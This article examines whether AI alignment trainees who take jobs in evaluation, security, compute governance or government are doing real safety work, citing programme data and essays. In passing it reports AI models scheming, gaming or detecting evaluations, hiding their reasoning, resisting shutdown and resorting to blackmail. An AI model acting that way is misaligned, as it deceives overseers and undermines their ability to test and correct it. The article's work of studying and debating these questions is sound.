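# Alignment trainees who take jobs in AI evaluation, security, compute governance and government

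## The trainees, the shortage of research posts and the four alternatives

Technical alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to notice when they don't. Training programmes have grown up around it since about 2021. Some are courses that last a few weeks. Others are fellowships, which are funded programmes, usually a few months long, in which an experienced researcher (the mentor) supervises a newcomer's research project. Trainees are people who have finished one of these programmes and are looking for a job. The obvious next step for them is a research post, a paid job that consists mainly of alignment research, but there are far fewer research posts than trainees. Four other kinds of work can use at least some of what trainees have learned: government AI institutes, independent organisations that test AI models, AI security, and compute governance,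 which uses AI chips and data centres as a means of making and enforcing rules on AI. People in the field disagree about whether a trainee who takes such a job has found another way of doing safety work or has settled for less.

### What the training teaches

Alignment research ranges from experimental to mathematical work. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the experimental work as mostly programming. A researcher thinks of a way to test whether an existing model is safe, then builds the test and runs it. There are fewer jobs in the mathematical work, which involves proving theorems about how future systems might behave.

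ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a course that focuses on experimental work. It lasts four to five weeks, takes about 30 people and meets in London. The autumn syllabus (ARENA, 2026) opens with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and study interpretability, which means working out what the parts of a network do. In one exercise they repeat a well-known experiment that traced how a small model picks the right name to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to ...". They then spend a week on reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding some outputs over others.

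The next week covers evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Participants write a multiple-choice test and run current models on it using Inspect, a software library from the UK AI Security Institute. They then build agents, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer, and try to get them to behave in particular ways. Participants spend the last week on a small research project, often replicating a published paper. For much of the course, they work in pairs on assigned coding exercises.

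The 26 people who completed the May–June round rated their own skills out of ten before and after. ARENA (2026) reports that average ratings rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations, from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. People gave the second ratings on the last day of a course they had enjoyed, so the ratings are better evidence of confidence than of skill. Still, the biggest rise was in evaluations, the subject closest to a testing organisation's work.

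MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship and has no syllabus of this sort. Its summer 2026 programme ran for twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. Most fellows settle on a research question with their mentor in the first weeks (MATS, 2026). In past rounds they have then written a research plan and, at the end, presented a poster at a symposium. A research manager checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. About three-quarters of fellows continue with funding for another six to twelve months, so most spend roughly a year in MATS.

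MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026) describes some of the projects. One pair of mentors wanted experiments on scheming, in which a model appears to behave well while pursuing some other aim. Fellows might deliberately build a model with this fault to study how it arises. Mentors from Anthropic pitch a range of projects, fellows try some out for about a week, and the work usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Another mentor's projects were realistic tests of defensive cybersecurity, which is already close to one of the four alternatives. MATS now also has tracks in policy, systems security and biosecurity, so "alignment fellowship" has become a rather loose label for it.

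### More trainees than posts

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what the field has published about its own hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. The field has grown a good deal since then, but hardly by enough to hire 2,000 people a year. The projection probably counts some people more than once. For instance, eight of the 26 people on ARENA's early-summer course came from AI safety jobs or other fellowships. Even so, the supply of trainees is growing. MATS (2026), for example, has moved to three cohorts a year.

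Places on the programmes are scarce as well. *Talent Constraints* puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3%, a figure from its author's unpublished research. ARENA had 571 applications for the course that 27 people started. For its summer 2026 cohort MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows them through the process:

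| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one team of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Most applicants want experimental work. In the summer 2026 round, applicants could choose several tracks, and 1,683 chose experimental work, 373 technical governance and 277 compute infrastructure. Only six of the 277 received an offer.

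All these rates measure competition for training places and shouldn't be read as the odds of getting a job. One person may apply to five programmes and get into the fifth. Still, a trainee whom research employers reject has often already been chosen over twenty or thirty other applicants for a training place. Most trainees also stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, a category that includes many jobs besides research posts.

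Extra funding does not immediately create junior posts, because junior researchers need senior supervisors, who are scarce. In 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders commonly said that each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before quality suffers, however much money is available.

### The four alternatives

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on them. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. Its American counterpart has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an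 eighth of UK AISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the American center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

A technical employee at such an institute spends much of the week devising tests, running models through them and explaining the results to officials who are not engineers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. The questions concern procedures that could be used for ordinary laboratory work or to cause harm. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Governments want such tests so that they can learn of a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, without relying on the developer's word.

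Independent evaluators do similar testing from outside the AI developer, to prevent the release of a dangerous model that only its developer has checked. Some also review developers' safety claims. ARENA has alumni at METR and Apollo Research, two of the better-known evaluators, and MATS alumni helped to found Apollo. 80,000 Hours separates tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as METR's work on GPT-4, from tests of whether a model would cause harm in practice. An engineer testing for an ability might split something worrying, such as breaking into a computer network, into tasks that a program can mark. The engineer then sets up the software that lets the model act, runs the tasks many times, and reads through many records of what the model did, since a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester set it up badly.

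AI security means protecting models, their weights and the computers they run on from theft, tampering and misuse, and defending others against attacks that use AI. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Much of the demand for security skills comes from AI developers. *Talent Constraints* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information-security skills. The daily work can be quite unlike alignment research. A security engineer at UK AISI spends at least the first year on platform and product security, which includes securing the institute's cloud systems and the software that tests and releases its code. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised a job building AI agents that harden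 the ageing control systems of critical infrastructure against known weaknesses. Applicants must be eligible for a security clearance.

Compute governance relies on the fact that training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make and which sit in data centres that are hard to hide. A government that controls the chips, or just knows where they are, has some ability to enforce its AI rules. Employers include think tanks such as RAND, the government offices that run export controls, and a few hardware firms and start-ups. A technical employee might spend a week estimating how many chips have reached a country despite an export ban. Another might work out how to verify a chip's location, or what sort of job it is running, without revealing its owner's secrets. Either project would probably end in a memo for someone with no engineering background.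 The concern is that a company or a state will train a dangerous model unnoticed, or break an agreement that others are keeping.

These categories overlap, most obviously at UK AISI, a government body that employs the security engineer described above. It also builds evaluations that call for security knowledge. Built In's *Cybersecurity Engineer* describes a job designing simulated networks and other challenges that measure how good new models are at hacking. UK AISI does alignment research too. The team in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency* works on the risk that models may detect and game evaluations, obscure their reasoning or behave differently under observation. A trainee who joins that team to study such behaviour has a research post, even though the employer is a government body. Whether a trainee got a research post therefore depends on the task, and the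 employer's name is a poor guide to that.

### What "consolation" would mean

Someone who calls one of these jobs a consolation prize may mean that the trainee took it only because research employers said no, or that the job does much less for safety than a research post would. The first claim depends on the trainee's history and preferences, and the second on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the trainee takes the job and what would have happened otherwise.

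Even plentiful evidence that trainees would have preferred research posts does not show whether the jobs they took instead reduce risk. A trainee who wants to do interpretability might be rejected by every research team, join an independent evaluator and write a test that leads a developer to hold back a dangerous model. That trainee would have done a great deal for safety in a second-choice job. Another might turn down an offer from an alignment team to join a government institute out of conviction, yet achieve little because no minister reads the reports they spend two years writing.

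## The view that these jobs are safety work in their own right

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before starting work at what was then the UK AI Safety Institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he gave two reasons for the move. The first was that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI. He expected many of the known approaches to work given enough time, but each still needed some important theoretical or experimental result before anyone could rely on it. The second was that too few people were working on coordination, meaning ways for companies and governments to agree on safer choices when competition pushes them to hurry. He said in TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) that "in the absence of sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead".

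Irving's new job was still technical, and he spent most of his early months on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. But the job's purpose was now to inform governments about the risks and help them act. People avoid a risky course more readily when they have safe alternatives, and he thought the institute had "enormous levers" for creating them. He was also relieved to move, because safety research inside a company can speed up AI as a whole. He thought that tradeoff was often worth making, but it had made him uneasy.

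Two years later, Irving no longer believed that most of the research worth doing needed a company's models and computing power. That belief had made him think he was setting technical safety research aside when he left DeepMind. "This was a bad take!" he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Company researchers have unusual access, so they tend to choose work that requires it, and can then easily conclude that this is the work that matters. Groupthink narrows their choices further. He now thinks that there is far more room for independent research than he saw at DeepMind, and that UK AISI does some of its good work as a part of government and some simply as an independent research group with talented staff.

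If a team at UK AISI is valuable because it does independent alignment research, that supports doing alignment research. It gives little reason to think that the institute's other jobs, such as running capability tests or briefing officials, are valuable as safety work.

### From a working method to a safer model

The argument for counting these jobs as safety work begins with the fact that an alignment method protects nobody until developers use it. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. He thought a developer might accept an algorithm two to ten times slower during a temporary pause but would find that hard in an all-out race, and that even a little government pressure could be enough to get developers to use the slower algorithm.

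Some methods need no such pressure. Developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Irving helped to establish, without a legal requirement because it also made their models more useful. So the argument is strongest for methods that take money or effort to adopt and give the developer nothing to sell.

A developer might accept that cost if it had clear evidence that its model was dangerous, or if a rule left it no choice. In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt argues that technical work inside companies does little to provide either, because safety teams answer to leaders whose priorities depend largely on competition. Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, wants AI to follow precedents from other industries. For example, oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of methane until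 infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, but without tests that outsiders can reproduce, developers largely choose how to measure their own systems.

Steinhardt adds that cost is part of the problem. METR often spends months of staff time on one set of evaluations, because people have to attempt the tasks for comparison and then read through what the model did. If testing were cheaper, many more organisations could do it. Companies also resist giving auditors access to their weights and training data. He thinks engineers could ease this with secure hardware that lets an auditor run an analysis without being able to copy the model.

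Rules can fail on a technical detail even when almost everyone agrees with their aim. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* (2026) gives the example of American export controls on AI chips. The first version, in October 2022, restricted chips above a certain level of performance, a definition that engineers could design around. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design, with one specification lowered just enough to escape the rule. The controls had political support, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another gap, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

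*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this kind of work technical AI governance and defines it as technical analysis and tool-building that help people see where a rule is needed, judge whether a proposed rule would work, and enforce it once it exists. On this view, security is part of the same work, because requiring a model to pass certain tests before release achieves little if somebody can steal the model first.

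Irving wrote in 2024 that every part of AI safety was short of staff and that technical work close to policy was shorter still. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) similarly argues that governing bodies need more technical expertise to set priorities, turn them into policies and enforce them. *Techies Wanted* (2025), an essay addressed to people with science and engineering backgrounds, describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model, which can strip out its safeguards, takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. On learning this, the policymaker apparently came to support restricting the open release of some models. The story is second-hand and concerns one unnamed person, but it shows how a fact that any ARENA graduate knows could be valuable in the right government office.

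If all this is right, one more technical person in these jobs can matter as much as one more alignment researcher, and possibly more. Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave, because the companies already employ so many that each additional one adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit. He thinks they resist this conclusion because each sees their own research agenda as irreplaceable. If they thought of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, they would notice that colleagues could take over much of the agenda and that few others could advise a minister. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform* (2024), had urged company staff to think seriously about the same move, because governments were still unsure what to do and so were easier to influence.

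Another reason Irving gives for working inside a government rather than beside one is that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. UK AISI staff would take their own results to another country's officials alongside those from METR or Apollo Research, and the officials paid more attention than they would have if the evaluators had come without UK AISI.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working on alignment at OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Many alignment researchers say they must work at an AI company because their research needs the newest models. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes replied that if research goes much better with this year's models than with last year's, it will presumably go better still with next year's. On her argument, most of the research's value then lies in the future, and the priority now is to secure as much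 time as possible once those better models exist. She suggested that this may be a reason to work on evaluations. Her argument depends on evaluations actually causing someone to slow down.

Barnes and Irving both argue against jobs at AI companies, which gives a trainee choosing between a company safety team and UK AISI a fairly clear answer. Their arguments are of little help to a trainee with offers from an evaluator and a small independent research group. Barnes thinks that most alignment and interpretability research would be better done outside the companies, but that is as much a reason to join the independent group as the evaluator.

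### Who could do these jobs

Many technical people rule themselves out of such work because they think of it as politics. *Techies Wanted* mostly argues against this. It says that most of the roles require neither a political background nor unusually good social skills, and it goes through them one at a time. Evaluation work requires programming, some knowledge of machine learning and experimental design. For compute governance, the most useful backgrounds are hardware, distributed systems and cryptography, and people can make many of the important contributions without knowing much about policy. Think tanks hire people who have never worked in politics. They also require less technical skill than research does, and a computer science degree with a couple of AI courses is often enough.

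The claim is weaker for jobs closer to political power. According to the essay, a congressional staffer needs at least adequate social and political skills and must be comfortable among partisans. Executive branch officials must tolerate a lot of bureaucracy, and those who are good at office politics tend to do better. 80,000 Hours agrees that even modest technical credentials are highly valued in Washington, but considers political and bureaucratic skill equally important in most policy work. It adds that explaining a technical idea clearly often matters more than being at the frontier of research. A trainee who likes building things and dislikes meetings could therefore follow the advice fairly safely for a job at an AI evaluation organization, but should be more careful about one in a legislature.

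Steinhardt would have a technical person build measurement tools and stay out of politics altogether. He thinks that a technical person who goes into lobbying or advocacy gives up their main advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. *Techies Wanted* is more favorable to policy jobs, so people who hold this view disagree about how far a trainee should move from technical work.

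Some reasons for trying a job outside research apply more broadly, including to managing research projects, running training programmes and making grants. People who understand how research works are useful in these jobs, but relatively few of them apply. A trainee can return to research after a year in one, and that year may be the only way to learn that they are better at running an organisation than at running experiments. The skills may also stay useful longer if AI takes over research engineering before managing people. Nobody knows which approach to safety will work, so the field is less vulnerable to a single mistake if people do different kinds of work.

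Trainees with an excellent research record have good reason to stay in research. So do those who expect AI to automate alignment research soon, because a year away would then take up much of the time in which human research still matters. The point about applicants is hard to check and could be wrong, since many more people qualify for a job that requires less coding.

### What its holders concede

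Nearly everyone quoted here has an interest in persuading technical people to apply. Irving's 2024 essay appeared on UK AISI's website and ended with an invitation to join, and in his 2026 essay he asks experienced researchers to take his old job. Barnes runs METR, and Irving had hired her at OpenAI years before. Steinhardt names Transluce among the places a convinced reader might work. *Techies Wanted* was written under a paid contract with the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board. These people aren't independent sources, though that doesn't make them wrong, since people who believe a job matters tend to take it and then recruit for it. Several of them also chose their jobs from a position few trainees are in.

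People who hold this view acknowledge its drawbacks. 80,000 Hours lists lower pay than in industry (a gap that grows with seniority), less job security, and less hands-on technical work than the job titles suggest. Barnes adds that a small organisation may offer worse technical mentorship than a company, though she thinks people learn fastest by taking charge of something themselves. Many American government posts are open only to citizens and require a security clearance. *Techies Wanted* accepts that much of an official's work may have nothing to do with AI risk, because the small part that does could matter a great deal. It also warns that a company can use evaluations to make itself look responsible. It considers this risk greater with a company's own tests than with outside ones, but possible with both.

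Irving accepts that some research is easiest inside an AI company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. Barnes wants some safety-minded people inside AI companies to put known methods into practice and to blow the whistle if a company misleads its regulators. Both mean their advice for the next person to move. Irving said that it would probably be bad if all the companies' safety researchers left for government at once.

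UK AISI has acknowledged that it finds strong junior people much easier to hire than senior ones. Irving had already written in a 2024 essay that the shortage of researchers near policy was worst at the senior level. He tells people early in their careers that few places combine a public mission, advanced safety research and good mentors so well. That is a reason for a trainee to want the job, but it does not show that the institute would struggle to hire someone else.

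Irving, the best-known advocate of this view, left UK AISI in 2026 and went back to alignment research, starting a nonprofit to do it. He says his original reasons for joining the institute still hold, and he clearly doesn't regard the government job as a mistake. He gives family reasons for moving to California, but these don't explain why he then chose alignment research, which he says he is excited about, over evaluation or policy work, both of which he could have found in America.

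The new organisation, Resolution, took several researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. According to its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), it hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so they could speak up loudly if they found alignment was harder than people hoped. They do not currently plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship, and acknowledge that competing for experienced staff may leave fewer openings for such researchers.

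## The view that they are a second choice that reduces little risk

Some of the harshest critics of AI evaluation are as worried about AI as Irving is. Gabriel Alfour co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour (2026) calls evaluation work harmful and thinks it plausible that people should stop doing it altogether. He urges people who do it because they are worried about extinction to consider campaigning instead.

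People who doubt the value of these jobs make four separate arguments. Few of them accept all four, and the arguments apply much better to some of the jobs than to others.

### Measuring a danger does not remove it

If nobody knows how to align a very powerful model, a better test shows the failure more clearly but does not fix it. Alfour says roughly this in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), where he describes evaluation and interpretability as "not the bottleneck" while companies race to build superintelligence.

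The test may also miss the failure. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a better prompt or tool might bring the ability out. Safety cases like those Irving worked on often assume that a model can't do harm with an ability it hasn't shown in testing. They also assume that testers will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability before the dangerous form arrives. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests shouldn't be the main way of ensuring safety.

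Models can also change their behaviour when they detect a test, a problem that David Manheim, a specialist in evaluation methods, discusses on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo worried in a *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024) that evaluations would turn guesses about risk into credible-sounding numbers, because whoever designs a complicated test makes many arbitrary choices and can get almost any result.

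These limits matter most when a test finds nothing. A tester who gets a model to break into a computer network has shown that it can, which is enough to raise an alarm. UK AISI accepts that a failed attempt proves much less, and it does not designate any system as "safe".

The best reply to this argument is that alignment researchers need tests too. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives checking whether an alignment technique has worked the same importance as developing one. Someone who values alignment research therefore can't consistently regard all evaluation as worthless. But this doesn't settle whether the field needs one more tester, or whether testing models for hacking or chemistry skills helps alignment.

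Defenders of those tests argue that people act on the results. Anton Leicht writes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that without evaluations much safety policy is "a blunt instrument", because policymakers need a trustworthy measure of how dangerous a model is if they want to base a company's obligations on it. A government can forbid a model's release even if it can't align the model. Whether any government does so after a bad result is an empirical question.

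*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, offers some discouraging evidence. People in AI safety had broadly agreed that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be an "absolute shut-it-down moment". Anthropic then published an experiment in which a model appeared to do this, and within days experts were debating whether it counted. When Anthropic's Mythos model showed striking hacking abilities, officials in ministers' offices asked whether it was just hype. The essay also acknowledges, though, that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have made politicians more aware of cyber risks than all civil-society groups combined. The author tells readers to discount the argument somewhat because CeSIA briefs policymakers.

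Alfour's own practice weakens his case a little. ControlAI has sometimes cited evaluators' studies, and now tends to use results from behavioural tests, namely a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist shutdown and Anthropic's results on models that resort to blackmail. A reader of the *Spectre* essay also pointed out that the British MP Ben Lake had discussed Apollo's experiments at length in a speech. Campaigners evidently find test results useful, so Alfour must object mostly to the organisations that produce them.

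This objection does not apply to AI security, because an engineer who stops a thief from copying a model's weights has removed a danger without any official needing to read a report. Compute governance falls in between, since a method for checking a chip's location helps only if someone has a rule to enforce.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing is when an AI company advertises minor safety measures to look better than it is. Critics say evaluators help companies do this, or in Alfour's words, "de facto help with their PR". He thinks AI developers should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. In his view, evaluators reverse this burden of proof by letting development go ahead until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous.

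He also doubts that evaluators are independent, because they need the companies' permission to test models and many of their senior staff used to work at those companies (he cites Irving, among others). He quotes Barnes's own statement that METR's early tests were not meaningful oversight, partly because a confidentiality agreement left METR without formal authorisation to warn anyone. One of his readers added that telling non-experts that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe may do harm even when it is true, because they relax.

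In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) makes a similar charge, "align-washing", against safety jobs inside AI companies. A company can point to its safety staff to fend off stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Ellen thinks some of these jobs are close to ceremonial, because the people in them can't keep up with colleagues who are scaling the models.

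Ellen criticizes alignment work, but the same reasoning extends to security. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so a security engineer protects the business as well as the public. If a company can show a government that its models are hard to steal, the government also has one less reason to restrict it. Still, a thief who removes a model's safeguards is dangerous whatever the company's motives for stopping the theft. Anyone who applies the criticism to security jobs must therefore also assume that the credibility a company gains does more harm than the thefts it prevents would have done.

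Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume bad faith. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and officials can see and understand them, and leaders will probably hold a model back until somebody solves them. Other problems are obscure enough that leaders may release the model with them unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones, so Dai thinks such work has low or even negative value.

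By this reasoning, securing model weights looks like a poor choice, because leaders can easily see that theft is a problem. Evaluation looks better, because Dai considers making an obscure problem obvious to leaders almost as good as solving it, and a good test can do that. A tester who shows for the first time that models hide their reasoning is doing what Dai recommends, while one who runs a familiar chemistry test on the latest model probably isn't.

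Dai's argument also requires leaders to wait until obvious problems are solved. One commenter doubted that they do, and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders ignore even obvious problems, solving those problems doesn't hasten anything. Dai's argument is therefore hard to combine with the complaint that nobody acts on test results, which implies that decision-makers don't respond to visible dangers. Alfour's argument avoids this difficulty if good results reassure people more than bad results alarm them, which may well be true but needs evidence.

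Evaluators' plans assume laws that require outside audits and laws that require action when an audit goes badly. Alfour wrote that neither existed. Commenters replied by citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one said that the code of practice under the EU law requires external evaluation. This is a stronger reply about audits than about action, since a law can require a test and still let the company release the model whatever the result. Others argued that legislators find it easier to pass a law when people already know how to carry it out. One compared this with American drug regulation, which began requiring companies to prove that their products were safe and effective only after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal.

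Some of the evaluators' recent work also fits poorly with the picture of them as publicists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Apollo Research (2026) warned publicly that governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access. Organisations that aimed to reassure people would be unlikely to choose these subjects. However, both still depend on companies for access, and Alfour reports that insiders have told him they can't criticise the companies for fear of losing it.

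Ellen's readers replied that safety staff can influence the colleagues they eat lunch with and blow the whistle on reckless behaviour. Ellen accepted whistleblowing as the crux and said that if some safety employees actually do it, their presence might still be good on balance.

Even if the charge is correct, it gives a trainee no reason to prefer a research post. Ellen was writing about alignment researchers, and Dai's argument began with unease about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further and describes a scenario in which safety research flourishes without rules to enforce its findings, so careful companies adopt expensive precautions and reckless ones overtake them. Someone persuaded by these arguments should probably go into campaigning.

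### Wasting a scarce ability

Few people can do original alignment research. If one of them spends three years running standard tests or filling in compliance documents, the field loses work that hardly anyone else could have done. Dai's essay supports part of this, because the obscure problems Dai thinks matter most are the ones researchers and funders tend to overlook.

The argument holds only if the trainee has the ability to do original research, has a realistic chance to use it, and couldn't use it in the other job. Most of the trainees under discussion don't have that chance. Someone whom every research employer has rejected isn't choosing between original research and routine testing. The argument is much stronger against a trainee who turns down a good research offer or who could get funding to work alone.

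The view also has some merit for rejected trainees. A shortage of supervisors limits hiring, so employers must turn away some people who would have become good researchers, and a routine job may keep those people from finding out that they could do research well. But some of these jobs aren't routine, such as those on UK AISI's model transparency team.

Some people in the field reply that research isn't its greatest need. The CeSIA essay cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest of any company, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, similarly thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would remove much of the problem if companies took them. On this view, a government official who gets companies to adopt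 five of those measures achieves more than a researcher who develops one more.

The reply depends on whether the known measures will also work for future models. CeSIA's head doesn't want research to stop and grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If the known measures work only for today's models, a few exceptional researchers could still matter enormously.

Asya Bergal, of the funder Coefficient Giving, suggests in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many of the latest hires at METR, Apollo, RAND and UK AISI could help to found or lead organisations that bring new people into the field, and would do more good that way. Bergal says the same of recent hires at Redwood and on Anthropic's safety teams, so this isn't an argument for taking research posts instead. Bergal presents the claim as an intuition, without a rigorous comparison. When Shlegeris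 heard it, he wasn't sure how many of those people had the skills for that work.

A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems. If so, research ability that looks scarce now may soon be worth less.

### Counting almost any job as a success

A fellowship that counts testing, security, policy and management as safety work can report a high success rate almost wherever its alumni go. Funders may then pay for more research training because alumni got jobs that didn't require it.

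In 2023 Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work, including those of an IT support engineer and a product manager. Ellen reports that 80,000 Hours took down one of the listings and changed little else.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a survey that 123 alumni chose to answer, and warns that the engaged and successful ones were more likely to respond. Respondents also judged for themselves how much the fellowship had helped, but their judgments can't show what they would have done without it.

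This is a good reason to distrust a headline percentage, but it doesn't show whether any particular job reduces risk. A narrow definition would also mislead. If only research posts counted, a fellow who joined METR and found a dangerous ability in a model would be recorded as a failure. Programmes can meet the objection by reporting each kind of job separately, which doesn't require agreement on what counts as safety work.

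A commenter on Bergal's essay proposed judging programmes by the incentives people face in the jobs they move into. Some jobs reward people for making AI more powerful, and others reward them for helping the public understand it accurately. A job in independent evaluation would probably do well by that standard, but a security job at an AI developer might not. Applying the standard requires knowing what people in those jobs do.

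### The facts that would decide between the two views

People who see these jobs as safety work in their own right and people who see them as a poor substitute for research disagree about four factual questions.

- **Who gets these jobs?** The worry about wasted ability matters most if employers mainly hire people who could have had research posts. If employers mainly hire experienced engineers and officials, many trainees won't get even their second choice.
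- **Who would have filled them otherwise?** A test that stops a dangerous release is valuable, but a trainee adds little by writing it if the next applicant would have written one just as good.
- **How much of the training carries over?** A trainee who has built evaluations may be useful to METR within weeks and still need years to become a competent security engineer.
- **Does the work change what developers and governments do?** If companies delay releases or governments tighten rules because of what these employees find, the complaint that measurement removes no danger loses most of its force. If good results only make it easier for companies to carry on, the charge of safety-washing is largely right.

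## Where fellowship alumni end up

Fellowships often report that about 80% of their alumni go on to work in AI safety. That figure usually counts a researcher living on a short grant the same as a tester on UK AISI's staff. It can't show how many trainees take jobs in testing, security, compute governance or government, or whether those who do wanted that kind of work.

### Profiles from nine fellowships

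The largest public dataset, from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done one of nine fellowships or were doing one at the time. Clay judged that about 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay produced these figures quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgment to decide who counted as working in AI safety. Clay told a reader that there had been no formal definition and described the method as "eyeballing it a bit".

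The 80% figure is probably too high. Clay could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone back to ordinary software work has less reason to mention it. The sample also includes current fellows, who are presumably easy to count as working in AI safety. The figure covers non-technical trainees as well as technical ones. MATS supplied about a third of the profiles, but the next-largest group came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and one of the smaller programmes, Tarbell, trains journalists.

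Clay's counts of people who did another fellowship afterwards are firmer, because a profile either lists one or doesn't.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 0 |
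| IAPS | 12 | 0 |
| All | 647 | 72 (11.1%) |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the total, probably because some people belong to two fellowships.)

Clay finds 11.1% surprisingly high, since none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more senior than the others. These people may have looked for a job and not found one. A commenter suggested, more positively, that a fellowship provides funding and mentorship for a career change, and some people need six months of that rather than three. The profiles don't show which explanation is right. The true rate is probably higher than 11.1%, because people tend to leave less prestigious fellowships off LinkedIn and current fellows haven't had time to do another.

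Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the sample (about 30 people) worked at frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, but outside their safety teams. This was in reply to a commenter who wanted to know how many alumni were helping to make AI more powerful. But some of the 30 could be doing AI security instead, because an engineer who protects a company's model weights from theft may well work outside the safety team.

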